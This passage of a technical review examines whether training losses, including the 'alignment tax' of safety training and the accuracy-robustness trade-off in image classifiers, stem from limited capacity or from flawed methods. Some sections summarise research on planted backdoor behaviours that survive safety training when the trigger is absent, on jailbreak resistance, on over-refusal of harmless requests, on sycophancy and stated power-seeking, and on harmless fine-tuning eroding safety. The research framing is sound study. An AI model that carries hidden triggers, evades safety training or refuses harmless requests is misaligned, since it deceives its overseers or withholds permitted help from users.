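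On average, the jointly trained model did slightly better than five specialists, each of the same size as it. It beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine tests, including both sets of competition mathematics, but scored about two points lower on each of the two coding tests. If there was a capacity trade-off, it was small and affected mainly code.

The merged model's lead over joint training is too small to settle which method is better. Joint training took 58.3% of the computing time needed to train and distil the specialists. The choice of merging method made a much larger difference to the score. A plain average of the specialists' parameters scored only 53.7, while a method that first resolves conflicts between their parameter changes scored 61.0 without further training. A merged model can therefore seem too small for its tasks when the problem is how the developer combined the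 specialists.

The models differed more in a skill that none of the rewards covered, which was judging whether their own answers were right after seeing the full reasoning behind them. The average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning. Joint training lowered it to 58.1, but the distilled model scored 81.0. This loss was not visible in the tests where scores had improved. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, since the distilled model was the same size, kept the skill and did about as well on the nine tests.

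The small interference here is consistent with the results of Ding and colleagues. The large losses they found came from training in sequence, and their joint model also stayed fairly close to the specialists.

### Conflicts within an update and between updates

If conflict is local, gradient surgery should work better on each module separately than on the whole network at once, as in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. Two models trained on mathematics and chat gave these averages over all the tests, which also covered instruction following and general knowledge:

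| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 |
| Surgery on the whole network | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Surgery on each module | 30.2 | 44.9 |

Modular surgery scored 4.3 and 4.5 points higher than plain mixing, but surgery on the whole network gained nearly as much. Modular surgery had a clearer advantage when the Llama model was also trained on instruction following. It averaged 32.6, compared with 30.3 for surgery on the whole network and 27.3 for plain mixing.

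The same experiments suggest a cause of failure specific to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from answers it generates. Training on mathematics made the Qwen model's answers less varied, and after it then trained on chat, it scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained on chat alone. When chat came first, the final model scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than a model trained on mathematics alone. The model that learned mathematics first may have had enough capacity to do better on chat but generated too few kinds of answer to learn how.

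Comparing gradients at a single point also misses what happens from one update to the next. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model one update on mathematics and then one on chat, and repeated this with different prompts. They measured how far the second update reversed the first one's changes to the probabilities of individual tokens. The amount of reversal correlated with the damage to mathematics at 0.40. The similarity of the two gradients at the same point correlated more weakly with the damage, at −0.19 for the whole network and −0.22 when measured by module. The evidence for the link with reversal is not strong, however, because the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.69.

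One training method gives one domain more weight at each update. It also discourages the update from raising the probability of tokens in that domain that the previous update made less likely. In tests on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters averaged 0.4822 with this method, compared with 0.4560 with modular surgery, 0.4300 with plain joint training and 0.4279 before any of this training.

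Much of the difference between plain joint training and the new method came from code. Plain joint training lowered the code score from 0.3310 to 0.2603, while the new method raised it to 0.4529, so the network had the capacity for better code. The new method also did better than plain joint training in mathematics and chat. Instruction following ended slightly below its original level with every method, so the new method did not remove all interference.

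The advantage almost disappeared in a model with 8 billion parameters, where the method averaged 0.3735, against 0.3700 for joint training with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Modular surgery scored 0.3266, lower than plain joint training at 0.3511. A developer can't count on either method to help every model.

### Reasoning against following instructions

A model that reasons well may still fail to follow a simple instruction, such as to answer in Chinese or avoid commas. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three such instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems and used a program to check whether 23 reasoning models followed them. The best model followed every instruction in only 50.71% of its answers.

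To test the effects of reasoning training, they also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on long worked solutions and then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its mathematics score rose from 13.59 to 32.82, while the share of its answers that met every constraint fell from 15.95% to 7.62%.

None of the training rewarded the model for obeying the constraints, although the result looks like a trade-off. When Fu and colleagues skipped the worked solutions and used only reinforcement learning, obedience was 10.48%. Adding a small reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer raised it to 14.52%, close to the original model's level. The mathematics score was then 24.80, 3.6 points lower than without the extra reward but 11 points above the original model. The same reward made almost no difference to obedience in models that already specialised in mathematics.

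Size alone does not explain how often the models met every constraint. The best of the 23 models had 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen3 family met every constraint in 43.81% of its answers, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 41.43%. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did slightly better than both, at 44.05%. The models also differ in training, but a shortage of parameters alone would not produce this order.

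Longer reasoning seems to be part of the problem, perhaps because it puts more text between the request and the answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised the share of answers in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model met every constraint from 43.81% to 59.29%, but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.00% to 63.81%. The parameters were the same in both cases, so this trade-off arises while the model is answering and is not evidence of how training divided the network's capacity.

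Reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, even without further training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to think step by step before answering prompts from IFEval, a test of simple constraints that a program can check. Accuracy fell in 13 of 14 models. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, it fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

When prompted to reason, the models often focused on the content and missed a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. Reasoning helped with some constraints, such as producing a valid data format or using a rare letter a set number of times. The researchers therefore trained a separate classifier to decide when a model should reason, which brought the Llama model's score back to 69.7%. The prompt caused the failure and choosing when to reason undid much of it, so the models must still have had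 the ability to follow the constraints.

A later training method improved instruction following in models that had already learned to reason. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained models first on requests with one constraint and gradually increased the number to five, with a reward for each constraint met. They kept mathematics and science problems in the training mixture, so the model still had to reason well to earn a high reward.

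In a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 61.7 to 71.7. The average over six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0. The model was therefore large enough to follow instructions better while keeping its general level of reasoning.

The average doesn't show a small loss in competition mathematics, where scores fell from 51.2 to 49.9 on one year's problems and from 38.7 to 36.0 on the next year's. Scores in logic and science improved. A second 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with a much better IFEval score, a slightly higher general average and slightly lower scores in competition mathematics. The method may have moved some effort away from the hardest mathematics, so these results don't rule out a small trade-off there.

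Ren and colleagues also improved obedience from 42.3 to 58.8 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 79.7 to 87.1 in one with 8 billion. They did not test larger models, such as those with 32 billion parameters, but a larger network of the same design has at least as much capacity, even if training does not always use it. The smallest model matters more for the question of capacity, because a limit should appear there first. However, their comparison of general abilities covers only the two models with 7 billion parameters.

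## Whether safety training costs capability, and whether size removes the cost

Safety training is post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or follow its developer's rules. It can make the model worse at other things, and researchers call this loss the *alignment tax*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it for any test of general ability as

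tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A model that scores 64 before and 57 after has paid a tax of 7 points. If the score rises, the tax is negative.

The formula measures the loss of capability but doesn't explain it. The tax is a capacity trade-off if every equally safe network of that size would lose as much; otherwise it is a defect. The networks compared must be equally safe because a model that learns little from its safety training may also lose little capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore proposes measuring the tax at a fixed level of safety, which few studies do.

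When someone later fine-tunes a safe model for another purpose, the model can lose safety instead of capability and start to answer harmful requests. A method that prevents one of these losses may not prevent the other.

### The first measurements

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce answers that people preferred, and called the result InstructGPT. They mainly taught it to follow instructions, and it still followed most harmful ones. It nevertheless got worse at two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), at HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and at translating French into English.

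Mixing in updates on the original pre-training text reduced these losses. Scores improved on all four affected tests, rising above GPT-3's level on HellaSwag but staying below it on the other three. In a separate experiment, a suitable weight on the pre-training text reversed the losses on both reading tests and barely lowered the reward. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the reward much more and never fully restored the reading scores.

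The network was the same size throughout, so much of this loss in capability was avoidable. The experiments don't show whether the remaining loss in translation was also avoidable.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of safety training on capability depended on model size. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and to avoid harm, then averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge and language. Small models scored lower after the training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also included solved examples.

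This looks like a capacity limit that larger models avoid, but it may have other causes. Most of the human feedback was on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better. The format of the multiple-choice questions also helped large models and hurt small ones, which made the change with size look more sudden than it was.

The gain in large models may also have come from easier access to skills they already had. Bai and colleagues applied the same training to models that they had fine-tuned on Python. Programming scores fell in the small models and rose in the large ones. But models given a couple of code examples in the prompt, and no safety training, scored slightly higher than the safety-trained models. Easier access to existing skills would also explain why the gain on the other tests disappeared when the prompt included solved examples.

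Bai and colleagues' experiments on *preference models*, which score answers and supply the reward, are closer to a test of capacity. Some of the training data compared answers by how helpful they were, and the rest by how harmful. A preference model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. When they trained on both and raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

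Large networks therefore had to compromise less. Harmful and harmless requests are different inputs, so a network that can tell them apart can satisfy both objectives. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models do this better.

### Lowering the tax without adding parameters

The tax did not disappear with later models. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training made reasoning models safer but worse at reasoning.

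Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to interference, and reduce it with a variant of gradient surgery. They choose a small set of examples for each ability they want to protect, such as 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. The gradient on each set shows which direction of change would affect that ability most. Before every safety update, they remove the part of the update that lies along these directions:

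new update = safety update − its component along the protected directions

A small step perpendicular to a loss's gradient leaves that loss roughly unchanged. This approximation gets worse as the model's weights change, so the method recomputes the protected directions every few updates.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes that could already follow instructions, using 10,000 safety examples. They trained the models either by fine-tuning on safe answers or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the tax on IFEval, the test of simple instructions, where a negative number is a gain.

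| Parameters | Score before | Tax, fine-tuning | Tax, fine-tuning with projection | Tax, DPO | Tax, DPO with projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 22.55 | 5.36 | −1.29 | 6.47 | 0.18 |
| 3 billion | 54.71 | 3.32 | 0.74 | 2.22 | 1.84 |
| 7 billion | 64.33 | 7.03 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 0.93 |

Larger models lost less capability when trained with DPO, but with ordinary fine-tuning the largest model lost the most. The model sizes are hard to compare because the safety gains also differed. Fine-tuning raised scores on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, by 48 points for the smallest model, 26 for the middle one and 46 for the largest.

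The smallest model again provides the best evidence about capacity. Fine-tuning with projection slightly raised its scores on all four tests of truthfulness and helpfulness, and it scored 85.4 on StrongReject, compared with 86.5 without projection. A network with half a billion parameters could therefore become much safer without scoring lower on any of the four tests. This suggests that its losses under ordinary fine-tuning came mostly from a flaw in the method rather than from limited capacity, although a model that starts with low scores also has less room to fall.

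Projection does not always eliminate the loss of capability. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then trained it with DPO, its IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3. With projection, the score fell only to 57.7, but the model was somewhat less safe, scoring 94.5 on StrongReject instead of 99.9. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, projection recovered almost all of the IFEval loss after the same two stages, but the final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 1.5 points lower than without projection.

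Mixing in general data had worked as a remedy for InstructGPT but did badly here. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding 10,000 general examples to the fine-tuning lowered the StrongReject score from 90.5 to 70.4 and slightly lowered the IFEval score. Training also took about four hours, compared with three for projection.

### What changes with size

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 language models. Within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, where models of different sizes had the same kind of post-training, overall scores rose quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. For example, Qwen3.5 scored 59.0 with 0.8 billion parameters, 73.4 with 4 billion and 76.3 with 27 billion.

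Above 4 billion parameters, the training method mattered more than size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score for resisting misleading changes in wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on outputs from R1, its reasoning model. Training the same Llama model on another model's outputs with a different method did far less damage.

The plateau fits the idea that very small models lack the capacity for safe behaviour. But the overall score also covers factual accuracy and secure programming, which improve with size for many reasons. The study has no scores from before safety training, so it can't show whether small models lost more capability from that training than larger ones did.

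Deniz and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for the refusal of harmless requests rather than a loss of capability. Across their models, those that better resisted attempts to get around the rules tended to answer fewer harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39. The link is loose enough to allow exceptions. GPT-4o scored 97.5 for handling harmful requests safely and 94.4 for answering harmless ones, while Claude 3.5 scored 99.3 and 67.2. But GPT-4o was much weaker against deliberate attempts to get around its rules, scoring 51.4.

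Canale, an independent researcher, asked how much training it takes to correct a model, and published the plan of the experiment before running it. The models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, each trained with a small adapter until an unwanted behaviour became rare enough. Canale assumed that the computing power this takes follows

effort = a·N^α

where N is the number of parameters and a and α are constants. One training example costs computing power in proportion to N. If models of every size need the same number of examples, α is therefore 1. A lower α means that the effort grows more slowly than the model.

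| Behaviour to correct | Estimate of α | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing common false beliefs as answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stating risky aims, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with whatever view the user states | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| A planted hidden behaviour, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| A planted hidden behaviour, trigger unknown | no estimate | no estimate |

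At an exponent of 0.48, a model 144 times as large takes about 11 times as much computing power to correct, but about a thirteenth as many examples. Only the first two results are clear enough to show that size helps, and both have weaknesses. Larger models gave fewer false answers before the training, so they started closer to the target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, with an interval too wide to show whether size helps. For both behaviours, the advantage of size appeared mostly among the smaller models and may disappear near 72 billion parameters.

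A behaviour can also become more common as models get larger without becoming much harder to correct. Before correction, agreement with the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct it did not clearly rise. Two extra runs at the largest size lowered the exponent to 0.83.

These exponents describe the effort needed to correct a model, and a model that is easy to correct could still lose a lot of capability. But Canale counted a correction only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of where it started. The 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky aims, because it lost capability as it learned. The smallest model in a second family, with 0.6 billion parameters, never succeeded.

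Canale's result is the best recent sign that safety training reduces capability less in larger models. Limited capacity may still not be the cause of the loss, since Canale used one simple training method, and Sun and colleagues removed most of the loss in a model of the same size with a better method, projection. However, their safety training had a different aim from Canale's, and nobody has tried projection on Canale's tasks.

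### Dividing the scores by width

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that the tax comes from narrow networks. Across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on HellaSwag rose as scores fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs, with a correlation of −0.989. When Amin divided both scores by model width, the correlation became +0.963. Four other model families showed the same reversal, and Amin concludes that the tax disappears once width is taken into account.

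None of these models had undergone safety training, so there are no before-and-after scores to compare. Amin measured how two abilities change together as models grow, which is different from measuring an alignment tax.

The division also creates a positive correlation by itself. Take four invented models, each twice as wide as the one before, whose two scores move in exactly opposite directions:

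| Width | Score A | Score B | A divided by width | B divided by width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 42 | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 39 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 45 | 36 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

The correlation between A and B is −1, but dividing both scores by width changes it to +0.996. The scores vary by less than a factor of two while the width varies by a factor of eight, so the divided scores mostly reflect the width, and both fall as it increases. Even if each score were the same in every model, the divided scores would have a perfect positive correlation.

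Amin acknowledges that division can have this effect and offers a second measurement. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the final layer reduced the similarity between the internal patterns for reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts from 0.725 to 0.639. A wider final layer raised the similarity to 0.805. This measurement does not depend on dividing scores, but the result concerns a single model, and the final layer had the opposite effect in the smaller and larger models tested. Similar internal patterns also don't show that a model can both be truthful and reason well. A direct test would give the same safety training to models with equal numbers of parameters but different widths, and compare how much capability each loses.

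### Why safe behaviour is unreliable

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails because other objectives compete with safety and because safety training generalizes more narrowly than the model's capabilities.

These two causes lead to different predictions for larger models. Competition between objectives should ease as models grow, as it did in the preference models, unless the objectives themselves conflict. Narrow generalization could get worse, because a larger model learns to handle more kinds of request in pre-training, and safety examples may cover a smaller share of them.

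Canale's results give some support to narrow generalization. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in models, set off by a particular trigger, and then trained them to give clean answers. When the safety examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the behaviour at every model size. When they did not, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of five models, including the largest, with 14 billion parameters. Evidently the models had the capacity to drop the behaviour, and it survived because the safety examples left out the trigger. One limitation is that Canale stored the hidden behaviour in parameters that the safety training could not change.

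Deniz and colleagues found similar unevenness in ordinary models. When they tested resistance to rule-breaking prompts, the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47 points.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, for the reverse failure. They argue that gradient descent itself can make a safe model unsafe, even when the new training data are harmless. A small move along one of a few sensitive directions does a lot of damage, as in the account of how later training damages a model's mathematical ability.

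Fine-tuning on a harmless task may start out perpendicular to these directions. But the gradient changes as the model moves, and the path can bend towards them. After a short training time t, the bend has carried the model a distance of about γt²/2 along the sensitive directions, where γ measures the strength of the bend and already allows for how sensitive each direction is. The damage is half the square of that distance:

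damage ≈ ½·(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Training for twice as long therefore does 16 times as much damage, so a model can seem unaffected at first and then lose its safety quickly. The formula holds only early in training, and only if the path bends towards the sensitive directions.

Harmless training can erode a model's safety, but it does not always do so. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion on several datasets, then rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, the Qwen model's rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42, but the Llama model's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. When they trained the Llama model with an adapter instead, its rating was 1.10.

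The experiments support only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also found that, with full fine-tuning, harmful datasets mostly moved the model further along those directions than harmless datasets did, but this did not hold for adapters. They did not measure the bend, because measuring it takes too much computation, or check whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

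Springer and colleagues' theory makes no firm prediction about how a model's size affects the damage from fine-tuning. In their formula, a larger model suffers less damage only if its path bends less during fine-tuning, and nobody has measured whether it does. Comparing their two models can't isolate the effect of size either, because the models come from different families. They also calculate that if fine-tuning moved a model in a random direction, the average damage would be inversely proportional to the number of parameters, given the same step size and total sensitivity. They reject this as a description of fine-tuning because real updates are not random.

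If the theory is right, protecting a fixed set of directions will not keep a model safe for long. Sun and colleagues found that protecting fixed directions also failed to preserve capabilities during safety training. Without protection, DPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.33 to 1.57. Protecting the directions computed at the start did not help, with a score of 1.50, but recomputing them every five updates kept the score at 3.35.

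## Accuracy against robustness: one failure and its rival explanations

The drawback of safety training has a close parallel in image recognition. Training a classifier to resist deliberately altered images makes it less accurate on ordinary ones, and researchers have argued for years about whether the data, the network or the training method causes this.

An *adversarial example* is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of the original test images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

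*Adversarial training* teaches the network on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make. It minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y)

where x is the image, y its label, L the loss, and the maximum is over every allowed change δ. A program searches for the most harmful δ, and the update then lowers the loss on the altered image. An early network trained this way, from 2018, has a *robust accuracy* of 44.04%, meaning that it labels this share of the attacked images correctly. Its accuracy on the original images is 87.14%.

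*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, networks robust to the attack described above were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on original images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points. For about half of the robust networks, Bunzel had no published accuracy figure for an ordinary network of the same design and used the figure for a related design. Leaving these out lowers the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and hardly changes the CIFAR-10 gap.

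### Data in which the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Every example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, each a random number whose average is shifted very slightly from zero towards the class.

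Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1. One weak feature alone is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the class more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, a mean of 0.03 becomes −0.03, and the average has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects it.

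If a classifier makes errors on a share e of ordinary examples, its robust accuracy in this task is at most

e × 0.95/0.05 = 19e

A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures.

The limit exists because attacked examples of one class look like ordinary examples of the other. When an example of class +1 has a correct strong feature, the attack makes its weak features point to class −1, so it looks like an ordinary example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Only 5% of ordinary examples have a wrong strong feature, and a classifier with 99% accuracy must classify at least four fifths of these correctly. It therefore misclassifies at least four fifths of the matching attacked examples.

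Accuracy and robustness conflict in this task, so neither a larger network nor unlimited data would help. Results on real images fit this account. Adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on ordinary images when there were few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits, but it lowered accuracy with the full training sets.

### Classifiers that are too simple

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) rejects this explanation for photographs, because people seem to recognise them both accurately and robustly. It instead constructs tasks in which a robust classifier exists but no simple classifier is both accurate and robust.

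In one task, the input is a list of 40,000 numbers, each of which equals the class, +1 or −1, 51% of the time and its opposite 49% of the time. For class +1, the sum averages 800 with a standard deviation of about 200, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each number by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000, which is enough to reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only one of the numbers withstands this attack, because a change of 0.5 can't reverse the sign of 1 or −1, but it is right only 51% of the time.

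A linear classifier can only multiply the numbers by weights and add them. The more numbers it uses, the more accurate it becomes, but also the more vulnerable to attack. Rounding each number to 1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely, so one extra step removes the trade-off.

The extra capacity can also be very large. In another of Nakkiran's tasks, the input is a string of bits and one tiny number that reveals the answer. The bits also determine the answer, but by a rule that is extremely hard to compute. An ordinary classifier can just read the number, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to work out the answer from the bits. If the rule assigns a random answer to every string of 30 bits, this takes a table of about 1.1 billion entries. A network that stores 2 bits per parameter would need more than 500 million parameters to hold that table.

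### Classes that are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in real image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
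| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

A few duplicates and very noisy images do not fit this pattern, and the figure for house numbers leaves them out.

Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r. The image is then less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class therefore labels every original and every attacked image correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off and that it is not intrinsic to image classification.

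Their experiments support this in part. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network labelled about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. It had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly but failed to generalise. On images of house numbers, they added *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, to a robust training method called TRADES. Accuracy on unattacked images rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and robust accuracy rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. Both improved without a larger network, so the network trained without dropout was inside the Pareto front. An ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate on unattacked images, at 96.66%.

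In their results on handwritten digits, one failure that looks like a lack of capacity came mostly from the training method. With a strong setting of TRADES, a small network correctly labelled 97.54% of original digits and 93.68% of attacked ones, while a larger network reached 99.59% and 98.73%. Plain adversarial training closed most of that gap, bringing the small network to 99.31% and 97.21%. Its accuracy on the original digits was then slightly higher than after ordinary training.

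### Whether the explanations contradict one another

The mathematical results are compatible because they concern different data. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the classes overlap because a normal distribution is unbounded, so any input could come from either class. Yang and colleagues' theorem requires separated classes. It applies to Nakkiran's hidden-bits task, where a robust classifier exists but may be far too large for a given network. A gap between classes therefore rules out a conflict in the data but not a shortage of capacity. Yang and colleagues partly address this with proof-of-concept networks that are accurate and robust on some of the image collections, but they leave open how existing methods could train such networks.

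The disagreement is about which case photographs resemble, and distances between sampled images cannot settle it. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the conflicting task with 10,000 weak features, any two examples of opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The attack moves each feature by only 0.06, so the sample would easily pass the distance test, yet no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and that the theorem is about all possible images.

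A shortage of training data is another possible cause. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a task much like Nakkiran's, in which a tiny number reveals the class and the other features determine it through an arbitrary rule. With 22 other features, each 1 or −1, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. A robust classifier can't rely on the tiny number and has to guess the class for the remaining combinations, so on average its robust accuracy stays below 51%. Even a network large enough to store the whole rule could not learn it from so few examples.

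On real images, Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robust performance. They also found that networks designed for robustness could fit their training images robustly, as Yang and colleagues had found with adversarial training. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors on new images. It remains a possible explanation, because a rule that works for all images may take more capacity than fitting one training set.

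### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how much robustness could be improved with more data and larger networks. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. They fitted a scaling law like the one for language models, with extra terms for how closely the generated images resembled real ones.

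The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

The formula also gives the best balance between network size and data. By following it, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network that reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. The previous leading network had used the same amount of computation and 267 million parameters to reach 70.69%. That network had been trained on too little data for its size, so a lack of parameters was not limiting its accuracy. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network that scored 73.71% on attacked images and 93.68% on the originals.

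To find out why the formula levels off, they examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images. If people labelled all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Some of the attacked images no longer showed anything recognisable, and others clearly showed an object from the wrong class. The researchers called 727 of them invalid because at most one of the four labellers had got each image right, and never with high confidence. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%, and the estimate for people would be 96.46%.

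If an attack makes a picture of a cat look like a dog but the test label is still "cat", a larger network can't solve the problem. This is a limited form of the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' task. It can arise even though the classes in CIFAR-10 are far apart, because the cat picture may be much closer to an image that people would take for a dog than to any actual photograph of a dog.

The human study was small, and its participants were members of the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the same images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Even if the ceiling is real, it does not explain the gap of about 16 points between the best network and 90%.

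In April 2026, RobustBench still listed 73.71% as the highest robust accuracy on this test. A modified version of the record-holding network had seemed to reach 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) likewise ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The loss of accuracy on original images also persists. Bunzel found that the ten most robust networks on this test scored on average 5.85 points lower on these images than the best ordinary network.

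Much of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable without a larger network. The 2018 network scored 87.14% on original images and 44.04% on attacked ones. According to RobustBench, another network of the same design scored 88.71% and 57.81% after training with a better method for varying the images. A network of the same width with fewer layers scored 92.16% and 67.73% after training with 20 million extra synthetic images. The 2018 network was therefore well short of the best combination of accuracy and robustness possible at its size, and data and training methods explain much of its failure.

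### Superposition

Robustness could still take up capacity, possibly because of how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has room for at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. When it reads one feature, it also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active. This does little harm if few features are active at once.

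Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of 100 feature values, h is the 20 numbers the model keeps, and x′ is the reconstruction. W is the table of weights, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative b removes small amounts of interference.

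Suppose one feature overlaps with 25 others by 0.2 each, and its bias b is −0.25. If one of the others is active with a value of 1, the reading is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, which ReLU turns into zero. An attacker who raises all 25 by 0.1 adds 25 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5 to the reading. The reading is then 0.25, although the feature is absent.

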